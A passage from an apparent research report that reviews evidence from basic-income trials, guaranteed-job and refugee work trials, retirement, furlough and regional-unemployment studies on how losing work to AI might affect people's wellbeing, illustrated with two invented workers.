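| Illinois and Texas | 1,000 people | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 2,000 people on $50 a month | Share in work fell by about 4 points |
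| Compton, California | 695 households | About $450 a month for 2 years | 1,402 households | Moderate fall in other income |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 people | $400 a month for 9 months | 730 people | No significant change |
| Baby's First Years, four cities | 400 new mothers | $333 a month for 6 years | 600 mothers on $20 a month | No effect found on mothers' employment |
| One-off payments | 2,073 people | $500 or $2,000 once | 3,170 people | Small fall in earnings, none in employment |

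The larger monthly payments reduced work or earnings, while the smaller ones had no clear effect, probably because few people could give up a job for $333 a month.

Two reviews published in 2026 are more positive about employment. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which together paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 that were randomised trials with published results for employment, the share of people in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, reviewed more than 40 pilots and concluded that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment".

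Most of these trials were too small to measure a modest effect on their own. The chance error in a comparison of two employment rates is roughly:

margin of error = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the share of people in work, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. For example, a trial in Stockton, California, paid 131 people $500 a month for two years and compared them with 200 others (West and Castro, 2023, *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*). If about 60% of people had jobs, the margin would be 11 percentage points either way. Averaging 30 trials of that size would reduce the margin to about 2 points, so a rise of 0.8 points would be consistent with no effect or a small fall. Only four of the 30 trials paid at least 500 people.

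The Economic Security Project also drew on studies that weren't randomised and on recipients' own accounts. Full-time work rose substantially in many pilots, but it might have risen anyway. In the Illinois and Texas trial, the comparison group's average household income grew from about $30,000 to $48,000, while recipients' income, not counting the payments, grew to about $44,000. The payments had slowed the growth of recipients' income, but a study that followed only the recipients would have shown their income rising by almost half.

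These trials suggest that payments of a few hundred dollars a month have little effect on whether people work, and that $1,000 a month causes a small minority to stop working. They are much weaker evidence of what people would do with a full wage for life.

### Germany, Finland and Kenya

Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen paid €1,200 a month for three years from 2021 to 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone. Researchers compared them with about 1,580 people who didn't get the money. Recipients worked about 40 hours a week on average, as did the comparison group. Recipients were more likely to change jobs or take further training, and reported being more satisfied with their work and lives.

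These results, published in 2025, are more encouraging than the American ones. They might differ because the German recipients had middling incomes and a stronger safety net, or by chance, because the group was small. People who live alone also have no partner's wage to rely on, which makes quitting riskier. Someone like Daniel might well use the money as these recipients did, to look for a job he liked better.

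Finland's trial was slightly different because it mainly changed the rules for receiving benefits. In 2017 and 2018, the social insurance agency Kela gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month without requiring them to look for work, and let them keep it if they found a job. This was about what they had already been getting in basic unemployment benefit, so those who remained unemployed had little or no extra money.

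Employment hardly changed in the first year. In the second, recipients worked about 78 days, roughly six more than other unemployed people. But the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for ordinary benefits, so the difference is hard to interpret. Recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, and the comparison group rated theirs at 6.8. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, so the two sets of respondents may have differed in other ways. If the difference in ratings is real, people out of work may be happier when officials trust them to manage their own time.

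The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial in rural Kenya. Adults in some villages get about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. In a second group of villages they got the same daily amount for two years, and in a third they got a lump sum. A hundred more villages serve as a comparison. After about two years, people who got money weren't working less overall, but many had moved from working for others to running small businesses. People promised 12 years of payments had started more businesses than people promised two, though both had received the same amount by then. The promise of future money apparently made people more willing to take the risk of starting a business.

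Cash may have this effect in poor countries because many people there have ideas for a business but no money to start one. *Skills and Liquidity Barriers to Youth Employment* (2022), which tested cash grants and training for young people in Rwanda, found little effect on total employment. At the final survey, the largest grant had raised monthly income by 72%, but the gains from smaller grants had faded.

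### Paid work or the same money in a refugee camp

All these trials changed people's income and left them to decide about work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) instead gave some people a job and others the same money for doing almost nothing. The 745 participants, about 30% of them women, were Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, aged 18 to 45, who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. None had worked in the previous two weeks, and 78% had symptoms of depression on a standard questionnaire.

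The job was to walk around the neighbourhood four times a day and record what 15 neighbours were doing. Workers marked pictures on a sheet, so they did not need to be able to read. The work took about two and a half hours a day, on an average of three days a week, for eight weeks. Workers were told that aid organisations would use the information to improve services. The researchers randomly assigned whole blocks of the camp to one of three groups. People in all three groups also answered a five-minute survey each week.

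| Group | People | Money each week | Work each week | Change in wellbeing index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 415 | 450 taka ($5.30) on average | About 7.5 hours | +0.21* |
| Cash | 165 | 450 taka | None | +0.06 |
| Neither | 165 | 50 taka | None | – |

The last column shows the difference from people who got neither work nor the larger payment. The asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The index combines depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, stability and people's sense of control over their lives, each measured in standard deviations.

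The three groups make it possible to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the work:

effect of money = cash group − neither = 0.06

effect of work at the same income = work group − cash group = 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15

About 70% of the benefit of having the job therefore came from something other than the pay. The 450 taka was a substantial sum for participants, more than twice what the average one had saved. The studies that Paul and colleagues combined suggested a similar split, but the camp trial avoids their main weakness because it assigned work at random.

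Life satisfaction was an exception, rising substantially in both the work and cash groups. Money alone seems to have been enough to improve how people judged their lives, as it was for Swedish lottery winners, but it helped much less with depression and stress.

Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations. By comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who hadn't. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which makes it less likely that they reported less depression only out of gratitude to their employer.

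### Why the refugees benefited from working

After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered them 200 taka, about $2.50, to answer a short survey instead, and most chose the unpaid work. The share of all workers who gave up that money is 55% in the paper's detailed figures and 66% in its published abstract. Almost everyone who accepted the extra week then did the work.

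This is more convincing than a survey answer, because people gave up money they badly needed. It also shows that many of them knew the job was good for them. They seem to have noticed this within two months, although Jahoda's theory might suggest that workers often miss what a job gives them. But they were agreeing to only one more week of light, part-time work. Marta might volunteer at a library for a week but still refuse to pick orders at night without pay.

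Hussam and colleagues found only limited support for Jahoda's list of latent functions. People who had spent more of their day idle before the trial didn't benefit more from working. Giving workers a calendar of their workdays in advance made no difference to their wellbeing, although everyone with a job had some structure. People given work had only about half a conversation more per day than people given cash. The clearest effect was on how valuable people felt to their families, which was 0.17 SD higher in the work group than in the cash group.

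Doing the work seems to have mattered, as well as having a job. Workdays varied from week to week, and each extra day since a person had last worked was associated with a drop in wellbeing of about 0.1 standard deviations. Hussam and colleagues couldn't vary most features of the job separately, so they can't say which one helped most.

Men who got cash without work felt less valuable to their families, and their depression scores were, if anything, slightly worse. Women felt more valuable and had somewhat fewer symptoms of depression whether they got cash or a job. Either one also strengthened their belief that they should have a say in household decisions. In this community people expect men to provide for the family, so a man may feel ashamed to take money he hasn't worked for. The same payment could increase the economic agency of a woman who had never had her own income.

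The difference between men and women is only suggestive, and the women who took part had husbands who allowed them to. But the difference is one reason to doubt that a basic income would affect everyone equally. A man who thinks he should be the earner might lose standing at home, while his wife gains some power there.

### A guaranteed job in Gramatneusiedl

In October 2020 the regional employment service began guaranteeing a job to every resident of the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least nine months. The programme ran until March 2024. Gramatneusiedl includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and colleagues studied mass unemployment in the 1930s. Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme and measured its effects in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

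Participants first had about eight weeks of training. Some then got subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise, restoring furniture, sewing, gardening or renovating buildings. They earned at least the minimum wage for their occupation, around €1,500 a month for full-time work. People who were ill or had other duties could work part-time. Nobody had to accept a job, but everyone offered one took it.

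The organisers tried to find work that suited each person. Werner V., aged 60, had sent more than 600 applications in three years and thought employers saw him as too old and overqualified. He got a job documenting Marienthal's history with the local museum. Michaela P., who had worked in a canteen, did an internship at a funeral parlour, where her employer noticed that she could paint. She now decorates urns and does office work there.

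Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs with similar ages, education, health and work histories. One person in each pair, chosen at random, started work four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the first group had started, the researchers surveyed both groups. The table shows their scores for financial security and the benefits on Jahoda's list, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

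| Benefit | Started first | Still waiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20* |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14* |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Social interaction | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The first group also scored 0.15 higher on a general wellbeing scale. Anxiety and depression were slightly lower, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Only 21 people in one group and 22 in the other answered these questions, so the trial could have missed effects that matter.

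Some of the improvement must have come from money. The first group averaged €1,280 a month, 44% more than the €888 averaged by people still waiting. Kasy and Lehner think the extra income is unlikely to explain such large effects, partly because cash payments elsewhere have done little for wellbeing. The table gives some support to this. Without the financial questions, the average difference across the other five benefits is still 0.09, compared with 0.11 for all six. But having more money can also help people keep busy and see friends, so we can't attribute all of the 0.09 to the job. A third group with €1,280 a month and no job would have shown how much of the improvement came from the money alone.

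By 2022 both groups had started work, so Kasy and Lehner compared them with long-term unemployed people in similar towns. Participants still scored 0.13 higher on the benefits on Jahoda's list, and they rated their social status 0.13 higher. But in 2021, people still waiting for their guaranteed jobs had already rated their status 0.12 higher than unemployed people in the other towns did. Perhaps they felt less excluded once they knew a job was coming.

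Only about a third of the people contacted in the other towns answered the surveys, so these comparisons are weaker than the original randomised comparison. But official employment records covered everyone, and they show that participants worked an average of 771 days over three and a half years, compared with 216 days for people in the other towns. The subsidised jobs accounted for most of the difference.

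### How far these trials resemble losing a job to AI

Participants in the cash trials could keep their jobs. The trials therefore measured something different from what would happen to Marta and Daniel:

effect measured by a cash trial = wellbeing with the choice of working, plus money − wellbeing with the choice of working

effect of losing work to AI = wellbeing with no job available, plus any payment − wellbeing with a job

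Free money made it easier for recipients who hated working to leave, but those who loved it could carry on. Because the money didn't force anyone to leave, even the best possible results wouldn't show that Daniel would cope with losing his job.

The payments were also too small to replace a full wage. Participants in Illinois and Texas received $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, while the comparison group's incomes averaged more than $33,000 by the later surveys. Most people couldn't have stopped working and kept their standard of living, so the small number who stopped isn't evidence that the rest preferred to work.

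Recipients also knew when the money would end, and the organisers reminded them repeatedly during the last year. Someone who quit at 30 would need a job again by 33 and might have a gap to explain to employers, which probably discouraged people from leaving work. But Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients used nearly all of the money as it arrived, on spending or on working less. Under a standard model of saving, a 30-year-old would use only about 10% of it in those three years and spread the rest over their remaining life. People may therefore spend a temporary monthly payment much as they would a permanent one, but be more cautious about quitting their jobs.

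The camp trial probably overstates what work is worth to people elsewhere. The refugees couldn't legally take ordinary jobs, and only 11% had worked in the previous month. They had little money and few places to go, and spent about eight hours a day on what the researchers counted as leisure, including naps and sitting idle. Marta has a choir and a grandson, so an extra free day would be worth more to her than to them. The work was also unusually pleasant, with short hours, no heavy lifting and no risk of losing the job. Forty hours a week monitored by a scanner might do people less good, or even harm them.

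A new job might also help a long-term unemployed person more or less than losing one would hurt Daniel. The people in Gramatneusiedl had been out of work for at least nine months, and many had given up hope of finding a job. Daniel would lose a career he had chosen and a group of friends.

A government could respond to AI by guaranteeing jobs instead of income, and the two work trials make that look more promising than cash alone. But the work in both trials had a use, so neither tested how people feel about work they know is unnecessary. Aid organisations were supposed to need the refugees' records, and people in Gramatneusiedl could see the furniture and gardens. If AI could do such work better and more cheaply, the government would be paying people to do things nobody needed them to do. The museum archive might still give Werner a reason to get up, but Daniel might not enjoy translating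 a contract if he knew a machine had already finished it.

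## Whether choice and shared joblessness soften the harm

None of the cash or work trials took anyone's job away, but AI could end Daniel's working life at 41 whether he liked it or not. The closest everyday equivalent is retirement, and Chan and colleagues cite American surveys in which more than 90% of retirees were satisfied with their lives. Unemployed people fare much worse, but lacking a job can't be the whole reason, since retirees lack one too.

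In a September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues conclude that people can live well without work under the right conditions. They need to have left by choice and to keep some control over their lives, without depending entirely on one provider. They need volunteering, hobbies or perhaps a state-provided job to replace what their old job gave them besides pay. They also need a decent safety net and a society that doesn't look down on people without jobs. On this view, the same person could cope well or badly with losing work, depending on these conditions.

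Chan and colleagues searched academic databases for studies, followed citations from well-known papers and searched again where they saw gaps. They prioritised meta-analyses, studies that follow the same people over time, and natural experiments such as plant closures. But they used their own judgement to decide what to include, so another team could have picked different studies. This matters most for the effect of other people's unemployment, where the findings conflict.

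Chan and colleagues left out trials of basic income because participants generally still work or need to, and because the trials already get plenty of attention. The first reason is fair, since very few people in the Illinois and Texas trial stopped working. But the omission means their claim that basic income is highly insufficient is an inference from groups such as retirees and unemployed people, not from anyone who received a basic income.

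### Whether people wanted to stop

The review describes a study in which Wang followed people through retirement. For about 70% of them, wellbeing hardly changed. About 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5% improved steadily, often after leaving stressful or unhappy circumstances. Wang found no group that became permanently worse off, although the data covered only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring.

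However, between 20% and 30% of retirees say they had no real choice about retiring. Some were ill, some lost their jobs and some had to look after a relative. They report worse physical and mental wellbeing than people who retired willingly, even after researchers adjust for health, income and the kind of job they had. Chan and colleagues compare their decline in wellbeing to that of unemployed people.

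Many people do badly, yet Wang found no group with a lasting decline. Perhaps many of those who had to stop work are among the 25% who felt worse and then recovered, but we can't check because the studies covered different people. If so, people who leave work unwillingly usually have some bad years and then adjust.

These surveys also rely on people's own accounts of why they stopped working, and unhappy retirees may be more likely to say their employer pushed them out. Illness is another problem, because it can end a career and make someone miserable, and a few health questions may not capture how ill they were.

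Mothers' wellbeing also seems to depend on whether their situation matches their wishes. In a study that Chan and colleagues cite, this was the main factor. Mothers who were at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with mothers who had to work for the money and would rather have been at home.

Wanting to stop work isn't quite the same as choosing to. Marta wouldn't choose when the warehouse let her go, but she might be glad when it did. Daniel might accept a generous redundancy offer because he knew his job would disappear anyway, and still wish he were translating. If wanting matters more than choosing, the option to leave voluntarily would help Daniel less than it seems to.

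Even people who retire willingly can miss what they gave up. *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early* (Hills, 2026) describes a Swedish study in which retirees who had based their self-esteem on their performance at work were more likely to have depressive symptoms. In a Chinese study of more than 3,000 retirees, former leaders of state work units were more depressed than their peers. Hills, a former president of The Washington Post, thinks the psychological mechanism is the same whether a role ends through retirement, layoff or automation. The evidence on unwanted retirement makes that doubtful, but Hills is probably right that people who built their identity around work have more to lose. Daniel is closer to that description than Marta.

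Choice doesn't prevent every kind of harm either. Chan and colleagues cite research that used differences between countries' retirement rules to show that retiring early lowers cognitive ability. A contented retiree might not notice the decline, and a question about life satisfaction wouldn't reveal it.

### Unemployed people who reach retirement

If other people's expectations cause part of the harm of unemployment, unemployed people should feel better once they reach an age when nobody expects them to work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb tested this in *Changing Identity* (2011), using German survey data from 1984 to 2009. They followed 696 people who had been out of work for at least two years before retiring and about 2,100 who retired from a job.

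When the unemployed people retired, their daily lives presumably changed little, and their household incomes rose by only about 6%. Yet their average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 out of 10. The average for people who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. Among the unemployed, 43% became more satisfied and 27% less satisfied.

Hetschko and colleagues explain this with identity theory, which divides wellbeing into two parts:

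wellbeing = benefit from goods, services and free time + benefit from fitting social expectations

An unemployed 60-year-old has plenty of free time but falls short of the expectation that people of working age should have a job. A year later, as a pensioner, the same person may spend their mornings in the same way but now fits what people expect of someone their age.

The rise of 0.35 points is half the 0.7-point drop that Layard and De Neve give for being unemployed at the same income. The comparison is rough because the groups differ, but it suggests that lost standing could be a large part of the harm that would remain if income were replaced.

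The gain was clearest among men. After adjusting for health, income and other differences, Hetschko and colleagues found that unemployed men with no earlier long spells of unemployment gained about 0.4 points more from retiring than men who retired from a job. The difference was close to zero for similar women, but women who had also been unemployed earlier in their lives did gain, so the contrast between men and women isn't completely consistent.

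In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, they add that retiring brought people's life satisfaction back to its level before their last spell of unemployment. They conclude in the paper that the lasting harm of unemployment comes solely from failing to meet the work norm. They argue that a lack of time structure or social contact can't matter much in the long run, because retirement doesn't supply either and people recover anyway. This seriously challenges Jahoda's view that people need these things from employment.

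"Solely" seems too strong, though, because retirement also replaces unemployment benefit with a pension for life, and Fryer would expect people to feel better once they could count on their income. It ends job hunting too. People who had been looking for work before they retired gained about 0.4 points more than those who hadn't, although that difference was only marginally significant.

The German results also complicate the claim that choice is what matters. Many of these people had to retire because the rules required those on means-tested benefits to take a pension as soon as they qualified. Hetschko and colleagues found that the gain was even larger for people who were forced to retire this way. So people can benefit from a change they didn't choose if it moves them into a position that others respect. But the study left out anyone who still intended to go back to work, and they are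 the people most likely to resent having to retire.

Chan and colleagues cite research from elsewhere in Europe, which found that depression among unemployed people fell by 23% when they passed their country's early retirement age. Their government payments and social activities didn't rise significantly. Marta, at 58, would soon reach an age at which people would assume she had retired, while Daniel would spend another twenty years explaining to strangers why he wasn't working.

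### Furloughed workers in 2020

During the first lockdown of the pandemic, the British government paid employers to keep staff who had no work to do. Furloughed workers officially remained employed and kept most of their pay, but they lost the daily activity of work and the company of colleagues.

*Cut Hours, Not People* (Burchell, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied British workers in April and May 2020. According to the University of Cambridge, workers who were furloughed or moved from full-time to part-time hours had about the same risk of poor mental health as people who kept working full-time. People who lost all their paid work were twice as likely to be at risk.

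A later analysis that pooled several British surveys was less reassuring. Its researchers wrote in Medical Xpress (2022) that furloughed people were 14% more likely to report low life satisfaction than people who kept working, and people who lost their jobs were 32% more likely. Furloughed people also had a greater risk of distress, loneliness and poor health than people who kept working, but a smaller risk than people who lost their jobs.

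By these figures, people who kept their jobs but had no work to do faced a little under half the extra risk of people who lost their jobs. The rest presumably comes from lost pay, lost standing and not knowing whether another job will turn up. Furlough might be more pleasant in an ordinary year, though, because lockdown made it hard for people to fill their time with choirs, clubs or visits to friends.

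Furlough also came with the prospect of returning to work. Someone on furlough could still tell people what they did for a living and treat the empty weeks as an interruption. If AI took over translation for good, the government could keep paying Daniel 80% of his salary and call it furlough, but he would know within a year or two that he had no job to go back to.

### Whether unemployment hurts less when others are unemployed

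Retirement removes the expectation to work from one person at a time, but if AI took most jobs, that expectation might weaken for everyone. *Unemployment As A Social Norm* (Clark, 2001) found some support for this in seven years of British survey data. Unemployed people had better mental wellbeing when their partner, others in their household or more people in their region were also unemployed. The effect was much stronger for men.

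A man whose neighbours are also out of work may feel less ashamed and find it easier to blame the economy instead of himself. He may also have more company. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2009), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany*, mention research showing that unemployed people make social contacts more easily where others are unemployed too.

But Clark's British study also found that other people's unemployment often lowered the wellbeing of those who still had jobs. The gap between employed and unemployed people can therefore shrink because the employed feel worse, which is hardly a benefit. The German study allows us to see how much of the narrowing comes from each side. For men, one version of its results amounts to:

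gap in life satisfaction = 0.625 − 0.014 × regional unemployment rate

When unemployment rises by one percentage point, employed men's life satisfaction falls by 0.010 on a rescaled measure, and unemployed men's rises by 0.004, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. About 70% of the narrowing of the gap between them therefore comes from employed men becoming less satisfied. Women felt worse where unemployment was higher, whether or not they had jobs. Clark and colleagues conclude that regional unemployment doesn't benefit anybody.

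### Why studies of shared unemployment disagree

The strongest evidence that shared unemployment helps comes from England. In *Staying Down with the Joneses*, Howley and Knight (2021) compared neighbourhoods of about 1,500 residents by the share of working-age people who were out of work against their wishes because of unemployment, illness or caring duties. This share ranged from 4% to 56%. On a 36-point scale of psychological wellbeing, the gap between employed and unemployed people was 1.86 points in the neighbourhoods with the lowest share and 0.52 in those with the highest.

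About half of that narrowing came from unemployed people feeling better and the rest from employed people feeling worse, although the decline among the employed wasn't statistically significant. The pattern was clear for men but not for women, and stronger for people over 45. An earlier version, *The externality cost of neighbour’s at work* (Howley and Knight, 2016), also found that unemployment hurt less when people thought of themselves as similar to their neighbours.

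Another possible explanation is that people in poor neighbourhoods have worse jobs to lose. Howley and Knight adjusted for how deprived each area was, but that doesn't account for job loss hurting less when the job was bad. If job quality explains much of the result, making everyone unemployed wouldn't reduce the harm to someone like Daniel.

Evidence from the rest of Europe suggests the opposite. *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?* (Hajdu and Hajdu, 2020) used survey responses from 130,264 people in 19 countries between 2002 and 2017. It examined changes in unemployment within regions and accounted for other reasons, such as benefit rules, that unemployment may be harder to bear in some regions than in others. When a region's unemployment rate was 10 percentage points higher, employed people's life satisfaction was 0.30 points lower on a 0–10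 scale, and the gap between employed and unemployed people was 0.26 points wider.

Suppose unemployment rises from 10 to 20 people in every 100, and that the gap was 0.97 points to begin with, which is Hajdu and Hajdu's average estimate. The total loss would be:

| Group | People | Change for each person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their jobs | 80 | −0.30 | −24.0 |
| Already unemployed | 10 | −0.56 | −5.6 |
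| Newly unemployed | 10 | −1.53 | −15.3 |

The newly unemployed lose by far the most individually, but more than half of the total loss falls on people who keep their jobs. The calculation depends on the associations being causal, which they may not be. Unemployment also usually rises in recessions, when people have other reasons to be gloomy, but AI could put people out of work while the economy grows.

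Howley and Knight may have found the opposite because they looked at neighbourhoods. If most people on Marta's street are out of work, she may feel less ashamed and still be able to find a job across town. High unemployment throughout the region may also ease her shame, but she may have little chance of finding work. Methods also matter, since researchers have reached opposite conclusions from the same German survey, partly depending on whether they allowed for differences between East and West Germany.

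Chan and colleagues describe high regional unemployment as psychologically protective and don't discuss these contrary findings, though they mention in a footnote that the Danish mortality study found job loss raised the risk of death more where local unemployment was high. On balance, the evidence that shared unemployment softens the harm is fairly good for older men who compare themselves with close neighbours, but weak for everyone else.

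### What would happen if most people were out of work

We can learn little from these studies about a society in which 80% of adults have no job. Under the formula for German men, the gap would disappear at about 45% unemployment, but in another version of the same analysis it would disappear at 78%, and no German state came near either figure. The European regions reached 33%. Some English neighbourhoods passed 50%, but most people elsewhere in the country still worked, and residents could see that on television or at the shops.

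The effects could also change direction, because other people's unemployment now makes joblessness more normal but also makes the remaining jobs harder to get. Hajdu and Hajdu found that higher unemployment went with lower life satisfaction among unemployed people who were looking for a job, but found no clear extra loss among those who weren't. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. If the difference is real, much of the harm comes from competing for scarce jobs, and people would have less reason to compete once there were hardly any jobs left.

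Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2010), in *Boon or bane?*, found something similar among German men. Regional unemployment did the most harm to those with good job prospects, whether or not they had a job. It did less harm to men with insecure jobs or poor prospects, and may even have made some of them feel better. Hetschko and colleagues remark that the hope of finding a job keeps unemployed people unhappy. This means that people might adjust better to the end of paid work than to a long search for the few jobs that remain.

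Marienthal is the best historical case of joblessness that nearly everyone shared, and people there did badly anyway. But they were also very poor, and the rest of Austria still expected adults to work. A better test would need a place where people had a good income and no job, and didn't expect to have one. Social norms would also have to change. Hajdu and Hajdu point out that unemployed people tend to suffer less where the work norm is weaker, according to studies that measure the norm directly, but that high unemployment doesn't reliably weaken it. In some studies, places with more unemployment had a stronger norm.

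### An hour or two of volunteering

A more relaxed attitude to joblessness would restore people's standing, but Daniel would still have to fill his week. Chan and colleagues are optimistic about volunteering. Among older adults, volunteers tend to have higher life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose and better physical and cognitive health. These benefits appear at only one hour a week, and more than two hours adds little. They are larger when people do a variety of activities and feel appreciated.

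If an hour a week does this much good, replacing the latent functions of a full-time job would be easier than Jahoda thought. But people who volunteer are probably healthier, more sociable and better organised than those who don't, and they might be happier even if they never volunteered. Following people over time doesn't fully solve this problem, because someone may start volunteering when their life is going well, or stop because they are ill.

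One hour of volunteering is less than 1% of the week, so it is a little surprising that it could noticeably change someone's life. It is easier to believe that the kind of person who volunteers for an hour is already doing well. Chan and colleagues don't estimate how much of the difference this selection explains, so the benefit of volunteering could be much smaller than it looks.

There is some better evidence that small amounts of work help. The refugees in Bangladesh worked only about seven and a half hours a week, and the job was assigned at random. The British workers who went part-time in 2020 had about the same mental health as those who stayed full-time. However, both groups had paid work, the refugees had little else to do, and seven hours a week is much more than one.

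Hobbies are also associated with better mental health in old age, but the same doubts about selection apply. Occasionally looking after grandchildren is associated with better mental health too, while being their main carer can increase stress and lower wellbeing, especially for grandfathers. Marta enjoys her Fridays with her grandson, but she might start to miss her warehouse job if her daughter expected her to look after him from Monday to Thursday as well.

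The finding about appreciation matters most for a world with advanced AI. A volunteer who drives patients to hospital knows that the patients would otherwise miss their appointments. If self-driving cars took them, the volunteer could still come along to chat, and many patients might prefer that. Daniel could help at an advice centre, but people might soon get better advice from their phones. So volunteering will probably suit people who are good company better than people who like being useful for their expertise.

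### Losing some jobs and losing nearly all of them

Chan and colleagues distinguish between AI displacing some workers and AI displacing nearly everyone. If Daniel's profession disappeared while most of his neighbours kept working, the work norm would survive and he would feel its full force. People who keep their jobs when others lose theirs, as his neighbours would, may fear that they are next, feel guilty, or stay in jobs they dislike because they don't dare to leave.

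If almost nobody had a job, Daniel would no longer need to explain why he didn't. His friends would be free on weekdays, and he could stop sending out applications. In the invented numbers for him and Marta, lost standing cost Daniel 0.5 points and Marta 0.2. If both regained all of it, his total loss would shrink from 1.5 points to 1.0, and her gain would grow from 0.3 to 0.5. Shared joblessness would help Daniel more than Marta, but the difference between them would fall only from 1.8 points to 1.5, because most of his loss comes from missing the work and the people.

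Some protections for people who lose their jobs exist only while others still work. A displaced translator can retrain, rely on a partner's wages, or vote alongside workers whom the government needs. When nearly everyone is out of work, few people have a job to go back to, and most depend on whoever controls the payments. Joblessness on that scale could reduce the shame of being out of work but make the loss of power much worse.

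The harm would also depend on when a person lost their job. AI would probably not take all the jobs at once, so the people it displaced early would spend years as exceptions in a society that still expected them to work. Norms can take a long time to change. Someone who lost a job in the first wave could bear the full stigma through their forties and fifties, while a child born that year might never learn to be ashamed of not having a job.

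## Whether AI is taking the good work or the bad

The people who lose their jobs to AI early may bear the most stigma, so it matters who they are. The same number of lost jobs would probably do more harm if AI first replaced translators and designers than if it first replaced order pickers and call-centre staff, many of whom would at least get some relief from toil.

AI can also take the good or the bad parts of a single job. Suppose Daniel's firm buys an AI system but keeps him on, and he rates each part of his 40-hour week from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

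| Task | Rating | Hours before AI | Hours if AI does the paperwork | Hours if AI does the translating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | 8 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Paperwork | 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Talking to clients | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Checking AI translations | 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Average rating | | 5.6 | 7.5 | 4.1 |

AI does 15 hours of Daniel's work in both cases. His average rises by 1.9 points if AI does the paperwork and falls by 1.5 if it does the translating. He has a job either way, so unemployment figures wouldn't show the difference.

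### How many jobs AI has taken so far

AI seems to have changed many more jobs than it has eliminated. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) reviewed the research as of July and concluded that it doesn't yet show definite job losses. They cite a 2024 study by Bonney and colleagues, which looked at firms that used AI. About 27% had used it to replace some of their workers' tasks, but only about 5% said it had changed how many people they employed, and some of those may have hired more.

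They also cite research by Bick and colleagues on how much people use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used it for their jobs, but only 5.2% of all working hours were spent using it. If users worked the same hours as everyone else, they spent about 12% of their working time on it, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. In the European countries surveyed, 32% of workers used it, for 1.5% to 2.8% of all working hours.

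In most of Gallup's surveys of employed Americans between 2023 and early 2026, only 3% to 4% thought it very likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years.

These figures could easily understate the losses. AI has become much more capable since 2024. Also, when a firm stops hiring junior translators, no current worker is displaced, but some young people miss out on a job. The figures also don't show which occupations have lost jobs. Researchers know more about where AI performs well. Nikolova and colleagues list writing, summarising, coding, customer support, consulting and marketing.

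AI can do most of a job's tasks without replacing the worker. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans starts from this remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent* and gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can spend more time on strategy. That lawyer's job has probably improved, but Daniel's would get worse if the remaining 10% were checking a machine's translations.

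### Which tasks AI can reach

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, tested whether AI is more likely to reach the tasks people like. They surveyed 202 American workers and kept 171 tasks that at least three of them knew well. For each task, workers answered 33 questions on a five-point scale. These included whether the task made them happy, called for new ideas, left them free to decide how to do it or helped them build relationships, and whether they did it only for the sake of bureaucracy.

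Ranjit and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, answer the same questions about 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations, as if it were a worker in each one. To measure exposure, they used an index that matches AI patents to descriptions of tasks. A task in the top quarter of the index counted as exposed, meaning that AI could plausibly do it or speed it up a lot, now or soon. They compared 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, all done mainly on a computer:

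rating = baseline + gap × exposed + sector adjustment + occupation adjustment + error

Here "exposed" is 1 for exposed tasks and 0 for others, so the gap is how much higher or lower exposed tasks score. The adjustments account for people in some sectors and occupations giving higher ratings to everything they do.

On seven of the 33 questions, the gap between exposed and less exposed tasks was statistically significant and at least 0.1 points. Exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom, and lower for emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. The exposed tasks included an art director's first sketch of a layout, while the less exposed ones included counselling a student through personal and academic problems.

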